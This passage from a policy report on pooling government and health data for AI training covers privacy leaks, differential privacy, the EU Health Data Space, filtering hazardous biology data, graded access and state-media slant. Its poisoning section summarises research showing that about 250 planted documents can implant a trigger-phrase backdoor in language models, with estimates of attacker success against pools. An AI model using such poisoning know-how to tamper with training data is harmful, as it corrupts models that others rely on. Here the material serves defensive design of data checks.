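| Model deliberately overtrained on a small dataset | 60% |

A 0.7% leak is harmless for mathematics web pages. At the same rate, an attacker could recover 70 of 10,000 patient letters, perhaps ten of them by chance. The attacker would need to know how a letter begins, but many begin with a name and date of birth, which a relative or employer would know. Shi and colleagues accept a small leak for ordinary data and recommend stronger protection for private data.

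#### What an update gives away

Updates can reveal even more than a finished model. For example, a simple model might predict a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, plus a constant. One step of training on one patient changes each input's weight by the model's error times that input, and changes the constant by the error itself. If the patient is 60, has a blood pressure of 150 and the error is 0.1, the changes are 6, 15 and 0.1. Anyone who sees the update can divide 6 and 15 by 0.1 to recover the patient's exact age and blood pressure.

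Reconstructing individual records from an update is much harder, though not always impossible, when the update combines data from thousands of patients. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping et al., 2020) reconstructed recognisable pictures from the updates of image models, including some updates averaged over several images.

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the coordinator. Each pair of countries agrees on a secret random number, and one country adds it to its update while the other subtracts it. In the example, the weighted updates of A, B and C are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.10. Suppose A and B share the number 7, A and C share 4, and B and C share 2. Then A sends 0.12 + 7 + 4 = 11.12, B sends 0.15 − 7 + 2 = −4.85, and C sends 0.10 − 4 − 2 = −5.90. The coordinator learns nothing useful from any one of these figures, but they add up to 0.37, the total of the original weighted updates.

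This protection fails if two of the three countries share their updates, because they can subtract them from the total to find the third country's update. It also hides poisoned updates along with honest ones, and it does not prevent the finished model from memorising training data.

#### Linking datasets

Removing names doesn't make records anonymous if somebody can match them with other information. In 2016 Australia's health department published the medical billing records of about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population, without names. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017), by Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne, showed that a few publicly known facts, such as the dates of an operation or of children's births, could be enough to single out a person. The researchers found apparent matches for several well-known Australians, including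 members of parliament.

Pooling adds to this risk when it links several files about the same person, because each extra fact makes the person easier to single out. The German Marshall Fund adds that standards of anonymity differ between countries and companies. A file that one member considers anonymous may therefore count as personal data for another.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the result of a computation, including a trained model. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a certain person's record and the other doesn't. A training method M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

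Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The chance of getting a particular kind of model is nearly the same whether or not any one person's data is included. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much that chance can change, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails, and it should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

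Suppose an attacker thinks there's a 50% chance that a certain patient's record is in the training data. Ignoring δ, the table shows the most certain the attacker could be after studying the model.

| ε | Largest change in probability | Attacker's certainty, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 8 | about 3,000 times | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks usually fall well short of them. The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, so it also protects against linking, which removing names does not.

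The usual method caps how much each record can change the weights in a training step, then adds enough random noise to hide one record. The noise matters less as the number of records grows, which is an advantage of pooling. But if each country adds its own noise before sending an update, C needs roughly six times as much noise as A for the same protection, because it has a sixth of the records. The members also have to decide what counts as one record. If a patient has ten scans and the method hides one scan at a time with ε = 1, the patient gets only the weaker guarantee of ε = 10.

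The loss of accuracy varies widely. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, trained from scratch with ε = 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens. It got about 26% of the questions right on a difficult school science test, while Google's ordinary model of the same size got 38%. On a trivia quiz the scores were about 11% and 40%. Google judged the model about as good overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier, but detected no memorisation.

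Models lose much less accuracy on medical images. Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained a model on more than 190,000 chest X-rays in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging* (2024). With ε of about 8, its average score fell from 0.90 to 0.87, on the same scale as the bowel cancer models.

An ε of 8 gives a weak theoretical guarantee, but it may be enough in practice. Ziller, Tamara Mueller, Simon Stieger and colleagues found in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024) that even very large values of ε stopped attackers from reconstructing images, with a negligible loss of accuracy. They conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent. Their conclusion is persuasive for image models, because even a weak guarantee blocks the worst attack with little loss of accuracy.

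The difference between VaultGemma and the X-ray model makes sense because the signs of pneumonia appear in thousands of X-rays, so hiding any one patient hardly obscures them. A trivia answer may appear in only a few documents, and differential privacy hides it for the same reason it hides a patient. This is a problem for pools, because the argument for pooling is strongest for rare diseases. If the ten members of a pool have thirty cases between them, noise that hides each patient may hide the disease too. Such a pool will probably have to keep its model inside a secure system and rely on controlling who uses it.

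### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space (EHDS) will use remote access on a larger scale than any data pool so far. The regulation, adopted in February 2025 (European Union, 2025), covers patients' access to their own records and the reuse of records for purposes such as research.

Hospitals, registries, companies and other holders of health data, apart from individuals and very small firms, are legally required to supply 17 kinds of data on request, including patient records, insurance claims, genomes and data from wellness apps. They normally have three months to deliver. Holders that deliberately withhold data or miss the deadline face daily fines. Repeat offenders can also lose the right to apply for other holders' data for up to five years, while still having to supply their own. The weather services' exchange has no such penalties, and the EU's collection of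 public-sector text relied on volunteers.

But the duty covers only existing data in its existing form. *EHDS* (2026), a set of answers published by TMF, a German medical research association, notes that the regulation does not require datasets to be harmonised or curated. Anyone who trains a model on records from ten countries will have to pay for that work or find data that others have already prepared.

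#### Permits and permitted uses

The regulation permits using the data to train, test and evaluate algorithms, including AI systems, as part of scientific research related to health or care. The research must contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and aim to benefit people such as patients and health workers. A model that finds tumours in scans would qualify, but a general-purpose chatbot probably wouldn't. The regulation bans using the data for advertising, for setting insurance premiums, or for decisions that harm the people concerned.

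Companies may also apply for access and use the data to develop products. Users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing, but the regulation doesn't specifically require them to release a model's weights. A company could therefore train a diagnostic tool on the records of ten countries and sell it to hospitals in those same countries. Whether a model trained on EHDS data serves the public interest depends on who builds it.

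An applicant sends one application, which goes automatically to the national health data access body in every country concerned. Each body then decides for itself, though it may recognise another's permit. A body has three months to decide, the data holders have three months to deliver the records, and the body has two more to prepare them, so a project could wait eight months even if everyone is on time. With the extensions the regulation allows, the wait could reach 14 months. A permit lasts up to ten years and is renewable once.

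#### Getting a model out

Users work on the records in a secure processing environment, the regulation's name for a remote access system. They get anonymous data where possible, and otherwise data in which codes replace names and other identifiers. They may bring in their own datasets only if the permit allows it (Schlünder, Bodi and colleagues, 2025, *Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment*). Users who try to re-identify someone, or who extract personal data, can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

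The access body must check every download and release only non-personal data. This is simple for a table of averages but not for a trained model, since European regulators don't treat a model trained on personal data as automatically anonymous. If someone could extract patients' records from the model, the access body could not release it. Lehväslaiho and colleagues expect a trained model to be released only after a privacy assessment and the access body's approval.

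They doubt that access bodies can check everything well, because that would take experts in every field of health research. They suggest training researchers to make their results anonymous, using software to catch obvious mistakes, and keeping a copy of everything that leaves in case doubts arise later. These measures are sensible for charts and tables but too weak for models, because nobody can recall published weights once a leak is discovered. An access body would do better to require an extraction test like FlexOlmo's, along with a stated ε, before it approves a release.

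Countries do not yet share a privacy threshold for releasing trained models. TEHDAS2, the EU-funded project preparing guidance for the EHDS, lists shared privacy criteria among the work still to do. In 2024, Rak's *Anonymisation, Pseudonymisation and Secure Processing Environments* criticised the draft regulation for leaving key concepts ambiguous. Until the access bodies agree on a threshold, one country may release a model that another would keep inside its secure environment.

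#### Training across several countries

The regulation encourages researchers to bring their questions to the data but doesn't require access bodies to offer federated training. Lehväslaiho and colleagues propose sending model updates only between approved secure environments, because nobody can guarantee that the updates are anonymous. One environment would coordinate the training rounds, and only the finished model would go through the release check. A single permit would need to cover all the data.

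The alternative is a central copy. If at least two countries ask, the European Commission may provide a secure environment that holds data from several countries. Personal data can move fairly freely within the EU, so this may often be simpler for a model that needs only European records. Federated training will matter more for national systems that don't release their records, and for partners outside the EU.

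#### Opting out and the timetable

Anyone can opt out of reuse at any time without giving a reason, and can later change their mind. But opting out doesn't affect permits that an access body has already issued. If a patient opts out a month after a ten-year permit begins, their records may stay in that project's data until the permit ends. Countries may also pass laws that let public health bodies use the records of people who have opted out, under certain conditions.

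| From 26 March | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2027 | The regulation starts to apply; deadline for the Commission's technical rules on secure environments and the cross-border network |
| 2029 | Access bodies start issuing permits; holders must supply most kinds of data |
| 2031 | Holders must also supply genomes and other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and data on social and environmental influences on health |
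| 2035 | Countries outside the EU can join the network |

The technical rules are still being prepared. The Commission has asked for comments on a draft of the network rules, according to forschungsdaten.info's *EU-Kommission*. Permits and data deliveries take time, so the first models trained on EHDS data are unlikely to appear before 2030.

Countries outside the EU will be able to join only if they follow the EHDS rules and give European users equivalent access to their own data. These terms are stricter than those in weather forecasting, where a country that shares little still gets forecasts. They also exclude countries that have few digital health records to offer or can't afford secure environments.

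Schlünder and colleagues note that the EHDS doesn't replace existing ways of sharing data, so hospitals and ministries that want to train together sooner can do so under separate agreements. The bowel cancer and glioblastoma projects both went ahead without the EHDS.

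## Unsafe, tampered and slanted data

Remote access, federated training and differential privacy protect the people in the records. They don't help when a file names nobody but its contents are dangerous, as with some laboratory data on viruses. They also can't show whether someone has altered a file, or whether a government has published a growth rate it knows is false.

Pooling can make harmful data worse, because it brings together files from several countries. It also spreads tampering further, because one member's careless checks affect everyone's model. But it may make false official figures easier to spot, because members can compare what neighbouring countries report about each other.

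### Files that are harmless apart

Files have combined sensitivity if together they reveal something dangerous that none of them reveals alone. Suppose one agency publishes a map of power lines and another publishes a list of substations awaiting repair. Each file is useful to engineers and residents, but the two together show where the network is weakest. Each agency could have approved its own file in good faith.

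A pool multiplies these combinations. If ten countries each contribute 20 files, there are 200 files and 19,900 possible pairs, too many to review by hand. The members would have to agree beforehand on a list of the kinds of data that shouldn't be combined, then check each new file against it.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that treats a virus's genetic sequence as more sensitive when someone joins it to measurements of what the virus does. An AI model can learn the link between the two, which it might not learn from either alone.

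Nobody can recall a file once it is public. The Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a progress report on an AI model of DNA, records more than 48,000 downloads of the model's training data in about a year. If a new file made part of that data sensitive, only the new file could still be withheld. In a pool, a country may therefore have to withhold its data because of something another country released years earlier.

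### Leaving hazardous data out of training

A developer can also remove hazardous material before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

The researchers trained one model on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text and others on filtered versions of it. The filter flagged any document containing at least two terms linked to dangerous biology. Removing every flagged document shrank the main training set by 8.4%. For the last stage of training, they also tried a less strict version, in which a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored many of them. This reduced the share of documents removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than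 1% of the computing used for training.

The researchers then tested the models on fairly harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than guessing, while their general knowledge was about as good as before. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, using about 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times as much as models could withstand when their safeguards were added after training.

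The experiment covered one subject and fairly small models that had not been trained as assistants. A filtered model could still use hazardous information supplied by a search tool, so the operators of a pool that offers retrieval have to check its document store separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text.

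In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training Evo 2, a model that people use, on about nine trillion letters of DNA from across the living world. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. As a result, the model did poorly on those viruses, and its scores for proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. The team published the weights, code and training data.

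In a later experiment, reported in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that filtering weakened models in the chosen area, especially larger ones. The effect did not last if the removed data remained available.

The protection therefore depends on the data as much as on the model. A pool that filters hazardous files out of its own model's training data protects very little if it then publishes those files. Much of the relevant data has also been in open sequence databases for decades, and no pool can change that. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data may be the main thing an attacker lacks, since extra computing is cheap. If they are right, whoever holds scarce hazardous data has more influence over safety than whoever trains the model.

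Filters also remove useful knowledge. The US National Academies' report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that nobody can pick out in advance the data points that would allow only the risky predictions. Developers would have to exclude large amounts of data, much of which vaccine researchers need. This is a strong objection to filtering a pool of disease data, but it matters much less for weather readings or court judgments.

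More precise filters could reduce the loss. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless test case. Removing tokens suppressed medical knowledge as well as removing documents did, with less damage to other capabilities. Their largest filtered model handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computation.

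Another objection is that filtering leaves developers with too little data. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, points out that the largest models need more text than developers have, and finds that with enough computing power it can be best not to filter at all. But Mohri studied filters for low-quality web text, not for dangerous material. Losing 8% of a training set might hurt a very large model more than it hurt O'Brien's, but developers can weigh that loss against the danger of leaving the material in.

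### Graded access

Governments can let only some people use hazardous data, rather than publishing or deleting it. Bloomfield and colleagues sort pathogen data into five levels by how much it could help a model gain dangerous abilities.

| Level | Who may use the data | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nearly all biological data) | Anyone | None required |
| 1 | Users under managed access | Signed logs, limits on bulk downloads, alerts for unusual behaviour |
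| 2 | Users who have proved their identity | The same, with hardware security keys and hidden marks that help to trace leaks |
| 3 | Users with approval for a particular project | Work inside a secure environment |
| 4 | Users who have passed screening beforehand | A secure environment with the strictest monitoring |

An independent board would write the classification rules. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and a local committee would review the decision by a fixed deadline. The board would handle the most worrying cases itself, and researchers could appeal to a separate body. Bloomfield and colleagues include the deadline and the appeal because American committees that control access to genetic data can take months, and their decisions are very hard to challenge.

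The rules would apply only to newly created data, from both private and publicly funded laboratories. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the approach, and that those who proposed it want most biological data to stay open.

The levels are still hypotheses. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict well from sequences alone, without the more sensitive measurements. If that is common, the levels will need revising.

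Access controls could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher, examines how the levels would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any significant outbreak under way, but that helps only after someone has declared one, and the first weeks matter most. A pool could reduce the delay by giving every registered user access as soon as any member reports an unexplained cluster of cases, and deciding about public release later. Registration needn't be slow, since GISAID already requires it of people who use its virus sequences.

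Graded access also needs other countries to cooperate. A researcher whose government restricts a dataset can look for something similar abroad, so Bloomfield and colleagues say the scheme can last only if every country with major biology laboratories adopts similar rules. This is an argument for pools, whose members could agree on one classification when they join. Judd (2026) makes a related case within the United States in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposing managed access as part of joining up separate biological data systems that don't work together.

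*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security non-profit, proposes controlling access to the finished AI tools instead. Members would then not have to classify every file, but this approach can't work for a model whose weights are already public.

### How few planted documents are enough

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger training sets safer because the attacker would have to plant more.

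Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of malicious documents needed to attack a model stays nearly the same as models get larger. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Some of the training documents taught the models to behave normally until a certain phrase appeared and then write gibberish.

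About 250 planted documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were too few. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of planted examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

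In a pool of a million documents, 250 tampered documents make up 0.025%. Under the old assumption that an attacker needs 0.1%, it would take 1,000 documents to attack that pool and 100,000 to attack one a hundred times larger. If the number needed is constant, 250 would be enough for both. In that case, adding members doesn't reduce the danger, and each new member gives attackers another route for inserting documents.

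Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the fault would survive the safety training that commercial models get, and further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar fault. They tested simple faults, so more complicated behaviour might take more documents to produce. They also didn't test models larger than 13 billion parameters, or models that forecast weather or read scans.

Even so, the finding changes what a pool should expect of its members. If each member's checks miss 5% of planted batches, an attacker who tries every member has a 40% chance of getting at least one batch into a pool of ten members, and a 79% chance with thirty. A sensible attacker would look for the weakest member. If nine countries catch 99% of planted batches and the tenth catches half, an attacker who targets the tenth has a 50% chance of success. A joint check that catches 80% of what the members miss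 would cut that chance to 10%.

### Signatures, samples and quarantine

A signed origin record shows where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Software computes a fingerprint of the file, which changes if even one character does. The ministry supplying the file signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and the pool checks the signature on arrival. An outsider therefore can't alter the file on its way or pose as the ministry without being detected. The signature doesn't stop a dishonest employee from altering the file before signing, and it doesn't show whether text the ministry copied from a website is reliable.

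Some entry checks on the contents of a delivery are automatic, such as comparing it with the member's earlier deliveries and flagging sudden changes in volume, language or source. People should also read a random sample. If 250 documents in the pool are bad and readers check a share r of the pool, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − r)^250.

| Share of documents read | If readers recognise every bad document | If they recognise one in five |
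|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22% | 5% |
| 1% | 92% | 39% |
| 5% | over 99% | 92% |

Pools of government text are small enough for people to check properly, which is an advantage over the web. Reading 1% of a million documents at two minutes each would take one person about 330 hours, or two months of work. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, perhaps 260 million documents, and reading 1% of those would take nearly 50 years. But readers have to know the language and the subject, and a planted document may look ordinary.

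When a check finds something odd in a document, the pool should hold back the whole batch until the contributor has explained it. If the pool records which batches went into each version of a model, it can retrain the affected versions without the suspect batch, provided the model is cheap enough to retrain, or drop the contributor's module from a model like FlexOlmo.

Some data must be used quickly. Yesterday's wind readings, for example, are of little use for today's forecast, so forecasting centres automatically check each reading against the last forecast's prediction and reject those that are too far off. Few other kinds of government data can be checked against such a good independent prediction.

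### When the official figure is false

All these checks rely on the member being honest. A false official statistic passes every one, since it has a valid signature and comes from the proper office.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite measurements of light at night to check whether governments exaggerate GDP growth. Economic activity produces light, which governments can't easily fake. For the same increase in light, authoritarian governments reported more GDP growth than democratic ones, even after accounting for many other features of the countries. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%.

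At that rate, a country that reports 5% growth has really grown by about 3.7%. After ten years the official figures show an economy 63% larger, but the true increase is 44%. A model trained on the official figures would overestimate how well the country's policies worked. As with mismatched definitions of unemployment, more years of data would make the model more confident without correcting the error.

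Other explanations are possible, since light may relate to output differently in different economies, but the timing of the exaggeration makes them less likely. An earlier version of the study, Martinez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), found a wider gap in years of low growth, before elections and after a country stopped qualifying for foreign aid.

The 35% is an average, so it doesn't prove that any particular government lied. Chan, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, and co-authors also used night lights and found signs that democracies over-report too. An overstatement of about 1% was associated with a 0.5% rise in voters' support for the government.

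#### Can a pool refuse a member's figures?

International bodies have responded to doubtful government figures with warnings, corrections and fines. In 2013 the IMF censured Argentina over its inflation and growth statistics. Until it lifted the censure in 2016, it kept publishing the official figures with a warning and also used private estimates in its own analysis. The EU has more power over its members' public finances. Its statistical office, Eurostat, can correct a government's deficit figures and publish the corrected ones, and in 2015 the EU fined Spain €18.9 million because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending.

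A data pool will rarely have Eurostat's legal powers, and a government whose figures it rejected might leave. But a training set doesn't need one agreed number. The pool can keep the official figure unchanged, put an independent estimate in the next column and record how each was made. A developer can then train on either, or train separately on each to see how much the result changes. Members would have to accept this rule when they join, because a government caught exaggerating won't agree to it afterwards.

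Refusing data makes sense in a narrower case, when a government won't explain how it produced a figure. The pool can do this without accusing any particular government by requiring a description of the method for every series it accepts.

Pooling also provides some of the evidence for detecting tampered or slanted data. If country A reports exports to B worth €500 million and B reports imports from A worth €300 million, at least one figure needs explaining, though the reason may be innocent, such as goods passing through B on the way to another country. Statisticians have long compared trade figures this way, and the same check works for migration and shared rivers. It doesn't work for purely domestic figures such as inflation, where a pool needs an outside measure like night lights.

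### Official text and its slant

Text can mislead a model even when it contains no false numbers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied this in six linked experiments, mainly on China. They collected news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or distributed and searched for matching passages in CulturaX, an open training set drawn from the web.

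About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part and roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking official websites would miss most of them.

The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 2 further on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a weaker effect in the same direction.

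Commercial models showed a similar pattern. When GPT-3.5 was asked the same political questions about China in Chinese and in English, human raters judged the Chinese answers more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions that were not about China, the raters split evenly between the two languages. Across 37 other countries, where the press was less free, models also tended to answer more favourably about the government when asked in the national language.

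The evidence on commercial models is indirect, because their makers don't publish their training data, and the comparison across countries shows only a correlation. The Llama experiment is more convincing, since the researchers controlled which text they trained the model on. It shows that a fairly small amount of state text can shift a model's answers.

Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of consistently worded text in a language that has little other text and is spoken mainly in one country. Many of the languages that public-interest projects want to help fit this description, including Maltese. Adding the EU's translation database to a large web training set would nearly double the Maltese text, so nearly half of it would come from EU institutions. Even if none of it were propaganda, the model would learn how to talk about the EU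 in Maltese largely from the EU.

How much slant matters depends on what the model is used for. A translation system is supposed to reproduce the slant of the original, so training it on ministries' press releases does little harm. Those releases are a bigger problem for an assistant that answers questions about pension reform, because its answers could favour the pensions ministry's position.

Members of a pool could agree more easily on which types of document to exclude than on which governments publish propaganda, a question that would split most pools. They could leave every country's press releases, ministers' speeches and state news out of the data for general assistants, and keep laws, court judgments and parliamentary debates. Debates are especially useful from countries with a real opposition, because they include its speeches. The pool could also cap the share of official text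 in each language and label every document with its source. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that filtering training data suppresses a model's knowledge better than its tendencies, adding independent newspapers and books may reduce slant more than removing official text.

### Who should do the checking

Each contributor, a joint office or an outside evaluator could check the data.

| | Contributor | Joint office | Outside evaluator |
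|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data | Knows its own file best but can't see what others hold | Can see which files would meet | Can test what a trained model has learned, but needs access to sensitive material |
| Tampered data | Can compare the file with the original | Can apply one standard to every delivery | Can test whether the office's checks work |
| False or slanted official data | Has a reason to hide it | Can compare members' figures, but depends on their votes and fees | Can criticise any member, if its funding is secure |

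Having contributors check their own data costs the least, and only they can tell whether a translation memory has changed since last year. But they can't see whether their data becomes sensitive when combined with other countries' data, and they can't be expected to expose their own government. After the 1937 Soviet census counted fewer people than Stalin wanted, the authorities suppressed it and had leading statisticians shot. Few statisticians today face anything like that, but many could lose their jobs.

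A joint office is well placed to check incoming data because it sees every delivery and can hold one back. But it is badly placed to question a member's reported growth rate, since that member helps set its budget. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral arbiter for disease data for much the same reason, arguing that American research oversight has relied too heavily on the bodies that fund or carry out the research.

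An outside evaluator is the best choice for checking official statistics and slant, and for testing the other two. For example, it could slip harmless marked documents into deliveries and count how many the joint office finds. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that outsiders can't easily judge what a model may have gained from data that a state keeps closed, so the founding agreement has to give the evaluator access to the files as well as the finished model. The agreement should also fix the evaluator's budget for several years and let it publish without the members' approval, because the most important findings will embarrass one of them.
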